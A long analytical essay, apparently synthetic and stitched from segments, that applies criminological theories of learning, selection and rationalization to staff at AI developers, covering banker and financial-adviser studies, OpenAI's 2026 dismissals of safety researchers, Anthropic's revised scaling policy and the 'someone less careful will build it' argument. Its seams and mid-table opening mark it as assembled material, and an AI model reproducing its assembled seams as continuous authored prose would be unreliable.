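| Trainers, for the rule | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A friend on the safety team, for the rule | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Her team lead, for skipping it | 6 | 3 | 18 |

She hears nine remarks for the rule and six against it, but the weighted totals are 14 for and 18 against, so she skips the rerun. If her friend spoke to her twice as often, the total for the rule would rise to 24 and she would follow the rule.

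Nobody can collect such numbers in practice, and Sutherland gave no formula for the weights. This creates the same risk of circular reasoning as the pressure explanation, so researchers have to measure, before she acts, what her colleagues think or do. Critics add that the theory neglects personality, since two engineers with the same colleagues may respond differently.

Learning also differs from obedience. Managers are more likely to offend when a supervisor orders them to. But an engineer who skips reruns only under orders will resume them when the orders stop, whereas one who has learned to skip them will keep skipping them without being told to.

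### A narrower claim than "bad culture"

Differential association identifies who teaches whom and what they teach, so it is usually much more specific than blaming a scandal on a company's culture. *Filling in the Gaps in Culture-Based Theories of Organizational Crime* (Trahan, 2011) cites an analysis that found about 73 different constructs used to define organisational culture. Differential association also predicts that two teams in the same company will behave differently if their members have different associates, whereas a company-wide culture should affect both.

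Management researchers have tried to measure culture through employee surveys, with separate scales for ethical culture, safety culture, risk culture and "masculinity contest" culture, in which colleagues compete to look tough. Worse scores generally go with more misconduct, although the results for risk culture are mixed. But as of 2026 the misconduct in these surveys was often minor or loosely defined. One scale of unethical behaviour has 37 items, ranging from doing business with disreputable suppliers to violating human rights. Some surveys measure only attitudes or intentions, and hardly any establish whether employees acted deliberately or did serious harm. A poor score at an AI developer would therefore be weak evidence that its staff would hide a dangerous test result.

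Sutherland based his case for learning partly on the persistence of offending. He wrote that many corporations that had violated antitrust law forty years earlier were still violating it, although their staff had changed completely: "variations in persons occur without variations in behavior". This counts against explanations based on a few bad individuals. It is weaker evidence for learning, because a company's market may stay the same for forty years and give each new generation of managers the same incentive to offend.

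Trahan proposes how a company could keep its habits as people come and go. Senior managers control pay, promotion and praise, and they tend to give these to subordinates who share their attitudes. Other employees then imitate the colleagues they see rewarded, and treat anyone who resists as a poor team player. Trahan also argues that a company can reward behaviour quickly and often, while courts punish it rarely and late.

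This account makes learning similar to incentive pressure, since both involve rewards, but the two lead to different behavior when the rewards stop. Managers who skipped a test only for a bonus would then run it, while those who had come to see the test as pointless would still skip it.

### Hiring, dismissal and divided information

Members of a team can all accept a risk without having learned to accept it from one another. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on an online forum, describes several other ways they can come to do so. Its example is an AI company that must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, so a company that followed only its financial interests would take the gamble. The essay then discusses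 how a company could take it even if nearly every employee would prefer not to.

Selective hiring can leave a company with staff who underestimate the danger of their work. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 10 percent, and 100 potential recruits make guesses spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent. If only those who guess below 5 percent join, the company will have about 25 recruits whose average guess is 2.5 percent. They sincerely believe the project is safe, and no colleague has persuaded them of it. This can happen without managers planning it, because worried people may not apply.

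Dismissal works differently, because the employees who remain may still think the risk is too high. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who complies, each employee can reason that they would lose their job by objecting and wouldn't change the decision. They could stop the project by refusing together, but they have no easy way to coordinate.

Compartmentalised information keeps employees from seeing the danger at all. Recognising a risk might require knowing three facts, each known to a different team. If the teams rarely talk, each can work carefully without anyone putting the facts together.

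The essay offers these as possibilities and does not claim to show which matter most. In the discussion below it, someone writing as an OpenAI employee informally describes selective hiring as "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company and others leave because of the stress. The commenter doubts that compartmentalisation explains much yet, but says that teams in a large company drift apart unless someone works to connect them. The commenter, writing before the dismissals of October 2026, also thought that the company rarely fired people for caring about extinction risk and that the few cases were hard to interpret.

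These are one person's impressions, and a current employee sees more of those who stayed than of those who never applied. Still, these impressions fit selection better than simple learning from colleagues. Another participant asked how people who talk every day and see the same evidence could reach such different conclusions about their work. The self-described employee replied that this was normal, because most people do not settle deep disagreements with their colleagues. If so, daily contact at an AI developer may change opinions less than Sutherland's theory suggests.

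### Business students and bankers

Researchers have tried to isolate the influence of colleagues in other settings. In 2005, Nicole Leeper Piquero, Stephen Tibbetts and Michael Blankenship studied corporate offending with a vignette, a short written case in which respondents say what they would do. Their later study with two colleagues, *Do Women and Men Differ in Their Neutralizations of Corporate Crime?* (Vieraitis et al., 2012), examined MBA students' intentions to promote or inhibit the sale of Panalba, the drug from Armstrong's role-play, and compared the responses of men and women.

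Researchers can use a vignette to test differential association if they also ask respondents what their colleagues would approve of. But the answers are hard to interpret, because students who would sell the drug might have learned from others that this was acceptable, or might have assumed that others agreed with a choice they had already made.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) measured actual behaviour with real money at stake. Maréchal explained in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that he wanted to know whether the business culture makes bank employees dishonest or whether dishonest people choose to work in banks. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned about half to answer questions about their work and the rest to answer questions about their leisure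 time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that each winning toss could earn them about $20.

Bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their coin tosses, which is close to chance. Those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2 percent, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. If the coins were fair, that would mean the second group lied about roughly one losing toss in six. A similar experiment with 133 employees in other industries found no such difference.

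Selection cannot explain the gap, because random assignment put the same kind of people in both groups. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bankers' workplace culture tended to tolerate or promote dishonesty, but warned that this might not be true of banking in general.

The warning proved sensible. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers at an institution in the Asia Pacific region and 148 at one in the Middle East. Thinking about work made no significant difference at either. In the Asia Pacific sample, bankers reported more wins than fair coins would produce whichever questions they had answered, so some in both groups probably cheated. The maximum reward was about $140, compared with $200 in the original experiment. A word-puzzle check also gave no sign that the work questions had made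 the Middle Eastern bankers think more about their jobs, though the researchers suspected that the puzzles were at fault.

The two teams partly agree about why their results differ. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks took part. Rahwan and colleagues expected that only banks with a sound culture would agree. Cohn and colleagues made the same point in their reply, which is reported in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019). They said that the bank they studied had been through several high-profile legal disputes and that banks with such a history would be less willing to let researchers in. Anyone who invited AI developers to join a similar experiment would face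 this selection problem too.

Even if the original result holds for some banks, it offers little support for Sutherland's theory. If bankers had learned from colleagues that cheating was normal, thinking about work should have made them expect more cheating from other bankers. Rahwan and colleagues note that it did not in the original study. The only mechanism with direct support in that study was materialism, which rose when bankers thought about their jobs. In the Middle Eastern sample, bankers who expected their colleagues to claim more wins also claimed more themselves. But they stated these expectations after tossing the coins, so they may have been excusing what they had just done.

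### Financial advisers after a merger

The best evidence that misconduct spreads between colleagues comes from US financial advisers. After regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont for fraud, many of its advisers joined other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) lists three possible explanations for such a pattern: colleagues may influence one another, similar people may choose to work together, or everyone may be responding to the same surroundings.

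To separate influence from the alternatives, Dimmock and colleagues used 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. In their example, a firm with branches in Boston and Chicago merges with another firm in the same cities. The Boston advisers get colleagues with a history of fraud, and the Chicago advisers get colleagues with clean records. Neither group chooses its new colleagues. Both worked for the same firm before the merger, so its pay scheme and its reasons for merging cannot explain a later difference between them. The researchers compared substantiated customer complaints about matters such as unauthorised trading and misleading statements over the three years after each merger.

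Advisers were 38 percent more likely to commit fraud after a merger if their new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud. The absolute change was small because fraud is rare. Only 1.65 percent of advisers with no recent record of fraud committed it in the three years after a merger, and a 38 percent rise would bring that to about 2.3 percent. An adviser's own past was a much stronger predictor, since 15.19 percent of those who had committed fraud before the merger did so again afterwards.

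Several checks support the conclusion that colleagues caused the rise. The researchers simulated assigning advisers to new branches at random 5,000 times, and the real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average simulated estimate. If weak controls at a bad branch had caused the rise, they would mainly have affected advisers from the acquired firm, who usually moved into the buyer's offices. But the researchers found a similar effect on the buyer's advisers. Larger branches also influenced smaller ones more than the reverse. The effect was stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, as Sutherland's emphasis on close relationships would suggest.

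Dimmock and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018. The estimate hardly changed when they counted only complaints that led to a settlement of at least $10,000 or a lost arbitration. In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (2018), Dimmock and Gerken put the increase at 37 percent and calculated that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through colleagues.

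The results fit some parts of the learning explanation better than others. Advisers seem to have been influenced mainly by their peers, as accounting for supervisors' records of fraud hardly changed the estimate. This seems at odds with Trahan's argument that bad values spread from the top, although the study looked at branch supervisors, not chief executives. Dimmock and Gerken also say that people pick up bad behaviour more easily than good. Sutherland's balance of definitions does not explain why, and criminologists have studied good influences much less than bad ones.

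The mergers also cannot show what advisers learned. They may have come to approve of fraud, as Sutherland's theory requires. They may instead have learned new ways to commit it, or noticed that colleagues who committed it kept their jobs. Gerken would not be surprised to see similar influence among doctors and lawyers. AI developers are a less obvious comparison because an adviser can cheat a client alone, while several people usually take part in a decision to launch a model, and any of them might object.

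### Evidence from AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of people who move between AI developers. The self-described OpenAI employee says that the company roughly doubled in size every year and that recruits from Google and Amazon formed clusters that kept the culture of their old employers. If this is right, the close group from which employees learn may be a handful of former colleagues rather than the whole company. But the employee is describing working habits in general and gives no example of anyone bringing a careless attitude to safety from an old employer.

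People who change employers are also not a random sample. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so the two companies' early staff had many associates in common. A researcher comparing the companies to find out what staff learned from those associates would have to account for the founders' decision to leave.

OpenAI has long held a shared belief in "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team and has since resigned, criticised a similar approach in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working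 people who try to make good choices, but he thought OpenAI still fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The company also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Staff who had learned only to launch first and repair later would have been unlikely to shelve it.

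Employees could pick up from colleagues the belief that any fault can be repaired after release. But they might also form it from the company's past successes, and Robinson's image of a sprint suggests pressure as much as learning. Iterative deployment is also an openly stated policy, so differential association in the strict sense would apply only if the belief led employees to skip something the company's own framework required.

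OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on October 1, 2026 is more relevant to selection. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

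The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) sets out both accounts but sides with the researchers. It notes that Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, and presents the dismissals as evidence that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

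If the researchers are right, OpenAI removed people who encouraged openness with outside evaluators. Those who remain would be more cautious about such openness on average, even if none had changed their minds. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing a confidentiality rule, and the dismissals are little evidence of its attitude to safety. Either way, other employees may have learned to say less to outsiders, though what else they learned would depend on which account they believed.

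### Data that could separate learning from selection

A single survey of employees could not show whether they had learned to accept risky conduct or whether objectors had left. Suppose 100 people join a developer, and 30 of them think it acceptable to skip a safety step. Three years later, 60 percent of those still at the company think so. Everyone may have stayed and 30 of the 70 objectors changed their minds, which would be learning. Or 50 objectors may have left without anyone changing their mind, since the original 30 would then make up 60 percent of the remaining 50.

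Researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly, starting before they joined and continuing after they left. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Views on joining | Views of the same people later | What happened to the objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mixed | More accepting, especially on teams that often skip the step | Many changed their minds |
| Selective hiring | Already accepting | Little changed | They never joined |
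| Departure or dismissal | Mixed | Little changed | They left |
| Compartmentalised information | Mixed | Little changed until people hear the missing facts | They stayed but did not see the danger |

Researchers could use company reorganisations to test whether employees of AI developers learn from one another, as they have used mergers to study financial advisers. When a developer combines two teams, some employees get new colleagues who have often made exceptions to the safety framework, while others at the same company get colleagues who rarely have. If employees do learn from their colleagues, the first group should begin to make more exceptions than the second. Researchers would have to check that managers had not placed people according to their views, and that the teams' exception rates had not already been diverging before the change.

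The same records could show whether people bring habits from one company to another. If they do, a team's exceptions should increase after it hires several people from a laxer developer. If the increase began before they arrived, that would suggest that the team had already changed and was recruiting people to match.

### Employees who object in public

The events of 2026 do not fit well with the simplest form of differential association, which predicts that people who spend years in a group will come to share its attitudes. Robinson criticised OpenAI after working on its safety team, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI voiced similar fears to Axios, and many employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. These people did not come to agree with colleagues who favoured moving fast, despite working alongside them.

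A defender of the theory could reply that the dissenters learned from colleagues too. A safety team is a close group, and its members may teach one another to take warnings seriously. Professional ties can also reach beyond the company. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board to broker a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning comprehensible. On this view, a dissenter has learned more definitions in favour of caution than against it, which Sutherland's theory allows.

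The reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because researchers can find a group to explain almost any opinion after the fact. Selection would also produce the same pattern, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for safety work. Studying employees who transfer between teams would be a fairer test. If colleagues shape their views, engineers who leave a safety team for a product team should gradually become more willing to make exceptions, and those who move the other way should become less willing.

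## Rationalization: reasons that make a risk acceptable

Sutherland thought that people learn excuses from their colleagues along with the techniques of an offence, and his student Donald Cressey studied how those excuses work. For *Other People's Money* (1953), Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers who had taken their jobs in good faith and later begun to steal. He found that each had a money problem he felt unable to tell anyone about, and had realised that his job gave him a secret way to solve it. Cressey argued that the men also needed a way to take the money and still think of themselves as honest, and many had told themselves that they were only borrowing it. Later writers turned these three conditions into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalization.

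The embezzlers needed to call what they did "borrowing" because they accepted the rule against theft. But Cressey's evidence is limited because he spoke only to men in prison, long after they had taken the money, and did not compare them with clerks who had the same problem and the same excuse but stole nothing.

### Five techniques and three later ones

Gresham Sykes and David Matza applied a similar idea to juvenile delinquents in 1957. They had noticed that delinquents often feel guilty, admire honest people, and distinguish between those they may harm and those they may not. People like this have not replaced society's rules with rules of their own. Sykes and Matza argued that they suspend the rules for a particular act, using one of five techniques of neutralization. Trahan gives a corporate example of each:

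- Denial of responsibility puts the blame on circumstances or other people. In a case of false reporting at the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich, one employee said that he had no control over the matter and asked, "Why should my conscience bother me?"
- Denial of injury is the claim that nobody suffered. A witness in a price-fixing case against makers of heavy electrical equipment called the conduct illegal "but not criminal", because he thought a crime had to damage someone.
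- Denial of the victim makes the injured people responsible for their own injuries. Manufacturers of a harmful contraceptive device blamed infections on women who had inserted it wrongly or had too many partners.
- Condemnation of the condemners turns the accusation against those who make or enforce the rules. Doctors who filed false claims with Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, said that its rules kept changing and that the people in charge knew nothing about medical work.
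- Appeal to higher loyalties presents the offence as a duty to something more important. Men convicted of fixing the price of folding boxes said that they had done it for the good of the company.

Some of these techniques are easy to use in large companies, because many people contribute to each decision and can pass responsibility to one another, and because managers rarely meet the people they harm. Trahan proposes measuring how far a company's culture favours crime by counting the techniques its staff use and the kinds of offence each can excuse. For example, "it was for the company" can excuse almost any offence, while "nobody was hurt" does little to excuse selling a product that has visibly injured people.

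Criminologists have since added other techniques, and three of them matter for AI. The first is the defence of necessity, which William Minor described in 1981. It is the claim that every alternative was worse. A factory manager might say that the plant would have closed if it had obeyed the pollution rules. Unlike someone who denies responsibility, this manager admits making a choice. The second is the claim that everyone does it. Executives in price-fixing cases often describe the practice as normal in their industry. The third is to weigh good deeds against offences, as did a dealer in stolen goods whom Carl Klockars described in the 1970s. An AI developer's managers might similarly feel that their spending on safety research makes up for a hasty launch.

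### Whether the excuse comes before the offence

An excuse can help to cause an offence only if the person has it beforehand. The criminologist Travis Hirschi doubted that offenders usually do, and suggested that many find their excuses afterwards. But an excuse that someone invents after one offence could make the next one easier. A developer's explanation for launching one model early might become its reason for launching the next one early too.

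Agnew, the strain theorist, tested in 1994 whether excuses come before the offense, using surveys that followed the same American teenagers over time. Most disapproved of violence, but many accepted excuses for it, and those who did were more likely to be violent later. Volkan Topalli found that the theory fits committed street criminals less well, because many of them felt no guilt and so had none to neutralize. Corporate managers are probably more like Agnew's teenagers, since, as Trahan notes, almost nobody in a company wants to be seen as a criminal.

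An experiment by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2011) gives better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers varied only how easily participants could justify a lie. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Only the first roll counted, but some participants were allowed to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair. They reported higher numbers than participants who rolled once, apparently because reporting a number they had seen felt less like lying.

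Research on corporate crime rarely establishes whether people made their excuses before the offense or after it. Most of Trahan's examples come from people explaining themselves to a court or a researcher after the event, when a good excuse might reduce a sentence. Piquero's vignette studies of business students measured excuses and intentions at the same time. The only evidence on AI developers is public statements, which executives and staff may have worded for investors, regulators or recruits.

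### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

The justification people at AI developers use most often is that stopping would leave the technology to someone worse. When fully stated, it has four premises:

1. Rivals will build the technology whether or not this developer does.
2. This developer is more careful than they are.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel out that advantage.
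4. By taking part, it can influence how rivals and governments behave.

The conclusion is that the world is safer if the careful developer builds. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how much this depends on each premise. Suppose two rivals are racing to build a very powerful system, and whichever wins has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful third developer joins, each of the three is equally likely to win.

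| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe if the third developer joins |
|---|---|
| Its own system carries a risk of only 10 percent | (10 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3 = 16.7 percent |
| It also makes everyone hurry, which adds 4 points to each developer's risk | (14 + 24 + 24) ÷ 3 = 20.7 percent |
| Its example also takes 2 points off each rival's risk | (14 + 22 + 22) ÷ 3 = 19.3 percent |

Joining reduces the risk in the first case, increases it in the second and reduces it slightly in the third. If the two rivals would have slowed down had the third stayed out, lowering their risk to 15 percent, joining would be the wrong choice in all three cases. Small changes in numbers that nobody can measure therefore reverse the conclusion, so people can easily believe whichever version suits them.

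The first premise is strong for one company acting alone. Several well-funded American and Chinese companies are building advanced models, and none would have to stop because another did. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* finds that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new computing hardware, would have a more ambiguous effect on catastrophic risk than an enforced global pause. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds a political reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

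The premise is weaker when it concerns what companies could do together. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on limits to the pace of AI, which makes sense only if rivals might change their behaviour. His proposal is consistent with the premise, because a rival might ignore one company's pause but accept a rule that applied to everyone, as in the race between two developers described earlier. So the premise can justify refusing to stop alone, but not failing to seek a joint stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

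In support of the second premise, Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see what is happening inside them, and whether it will hold a model back when something looks wrong. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to employees', before any law required it. But staff at every developer can believe their company is the careful one, and they know much more about their own company's precautions than about anyone else's.

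A developer can also be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Bridge engineers, they write, aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, so even the low end of his range is 10,000 times that limit. A defender can answer that a town can decide not to build a bridge, whereas no single company can decide that nobody will build AI, but this answer again relies on the first premise.

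The third premise has the least support in the companies' own history. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders of all three cited safety among their reasons, and each new company added another competitor. Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to improve the behaviour of others, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. To judge whether this is enough, outsiders would need a reliable estimate of how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, and nobody has one.

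Amodei supports the fourth premise with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The influence of safety frameworks is a stronger example because outsiders can check it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

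Influence among developers can also loosen restrictions, as when four of them dropped their bans on military use within two years of one another. Critics add that Amodei, as the head of a leading company, makes a pause less likely by calling it infeasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

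People can also make this argument without most of its premises. Musk, who had once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he had come to realise "it's happening whether I do it or not", and so would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it were not. Musk's version needs only the first premise. Because it includes no reason to think that his taking part makes anyone safer, it is much closer to a denial of responsibility than Amodei's version.

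### Telling a sound reason from a rationalization

A manager who justifies a launch by saying "a careless rival would take the market" may be right, but may also have wanted to launch anyway. Whether an argument is sound is a separate question from whether it led to the decision, because people can adopt a good argument for bad reasons or be sincerely persuaded by a bad one. To find out what caused a decision, researchers can ask three questions about the reason given for it.

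One way to test whether a reason led to a decision is to check which came first. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test to the claim that China will build dangerous AI if American companies do not. They say that people at OpenAI gave other reasons when the company began and adopted this one later, when worried members of the public asked them to explain themselves. If so, fear of China cannot explain why the company started. It could still explain why the company continued, since China's AI industry is much stronger than it was in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares present their account of these motives as a guess.

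Another test is whether people apply the reason when it goes against their interests. "Someone less careful will build it" usually supports what a developer's investors want anyway, so acting on it is weak evidence that the developer believes it. But sometimes the argument works against the developer. If a rival were more careful, a developer that believed the argument should be willing to let the rival lead. It should also give away safety methods that make its own product more attractive, because they would reduce the danger from everyone else's. A developer that cited careless rivals when it wanted to launch, but ignored the argument in these cases, would be using it as an excuse.

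Finally, researchers can ask what evidence would change the person's mind. Someone with a sound reason should be able to name, in advance, facts that would defeat it. For the "someone less careful" argument, these might be a binding agreement among rivals or an outside assessment that found the developer no safer than the others. A person who responds to each such fact by giving a new reason for the same decision probably didn't base the decision on the reasons given.

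These tests can mislead. A reason given late may be sound because circumstances have changed, and a careful company can prepare its excuses early. A company with little money might fail the cost test because it can't afford to pass, even if its managers are sincere. The tests are therefore most useful together.

### Anthropic's revision of its safety framework

The tests apply fairly directly to a change Anthropic made to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed in the first version, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Later versions kept this commitment until version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026.

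Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and "Risk Reports" with provisions for publication and outside review. The policy no longer includes the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's main argument for this change, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

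Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old commitments had distorted the company's planning and that the new structure would lead to more achievable work on reducing risk. He also denied that Anthropic had simply abandoned a binding promise. The company had always been able to revise the policy, he wrote, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

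Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects to the revision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and treats it as a matter of trust. He lists a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and notes that Karnofsky did not work at the company when it made them. Readers of Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued over whether the old promise had ever been unconditional. One quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a company would delay a model "if needed" until protections were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

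Whether this was misconduct depends on what the company had promised. A company that openly changes a policy it had reserved the right to change has not broken a promise in the ordinary sense. If its leaders had let employees and the public rely on a firmer promise than the text contained, the complaint would be that they misled people, and the evidence would be in what they told recruits and legislators before 2026.

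The timing supports Anthropic's stated reason fairly well. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready*, in 2023, that he would favour a global pause if everyone shared his views about the risks, but was unsure whether a partial pause would help. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also contained a clause about less careful rivals. The company therefore did not invent the argument in February 2026 to excuse a decision it had already made. But if people at Anthropic doubted from the start that it should pause alone, they had less reason to promise a pause. Since a promise about distant dangers is easy to keep until the dangers are near, it would help to know whether, by early 2026, the company expected the old promise to force it to stop soon.

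The same question of timing applies to the critics. In response to the revision, Yudkowsky asked people to recognise that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that he would gladly do so, but first wanted to see where Yudkowsky had said so before the revision.

Events since February give some evidence of whether Anthropic will accept a disadvantage against its rivals. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also committed the company to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help develop the next. Both steps could let rivals gain ground, so they seem to conflict with the argument from careless rivals. Anthropic was thus not using the argument to excuse every kind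 of haste. But it may have given up little. The training delay lasted six weeks, during which other research continued, and in Lifland's model it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The waiting period would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

Anthropic's reasoning is weakest on what would change its mind. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he does not say there what evidence would persuade him. The old policy was more useful because it named the protections that had to be ready and the consequence if they were not. Under the new one, outsiders must judge the company mainly by its reports and goals, and Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July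 8. Evidence has at least changed Amodei's view of how fast to go. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By September 2026, the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that the industry must slow down, though he still thought Anthropic should build AI.

Together, the answers do not show that the revision was a rationalization. Anthropic's stated reason predated the decision, and the company later accepted some delay, though perhaps it gave up little by doing so. But Anthropic replaced a commitment that outsiders could have used to test its sincerity with one that depends more on its own judgment. OpenAI's clause about rivals deserves the same scrutiny, although OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused some training in August 2026.

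### Staff who admit the danger and keep working

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training models, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, but concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of tasks.

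Coxon saw Anthropic from the inside only briefly. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, and notes that he did not work on safety. But he gave up money to go, leaving two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

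Two of Coxon's colleagues then publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than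 he disagreed.

These statements are almost the opposite of a denial of injury, and none of the three men attacked Coxon for criticising them. If they were neutralizing anything, they must have used other techniques. The defence of necessity fits best. Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic as understanding the stakes but believing that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This excuse is unusually strong because a person who believes it can admit to any amount of danger. Greater danger makes it more important that the right people are in charge, so news that would lead most people to stop can become a reason to go on.

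Marks's reference to commercial pressure could be a denial of responsibility if he offered it as an excuse, but he may only have been describing how companies behave. Coxon attacked this excuse when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". An appeal to higher loyalties is also plausible, since Amodei writes of curing most major diseases and of a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. People who spend most of their time on safety research while their employer builds more powerful models might weigh their good deeds against harm, but nothing Hubinger or Marks wrote shows that they think this way.

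They may not be rationalizing. Someone who sincerely believes that working at Anthropic lowers the chance of a catastrophe has nothing to excuse. This is easier to believe of Hubinger than of a researcher who makes models more capable, because Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger. If he left, the company would keep building models with one fewer experienced person trying to make them safe. Hubinger could therefore do without the third premise of the "someone less careful" argument, while a researcher on Coxon's former team would need all four.

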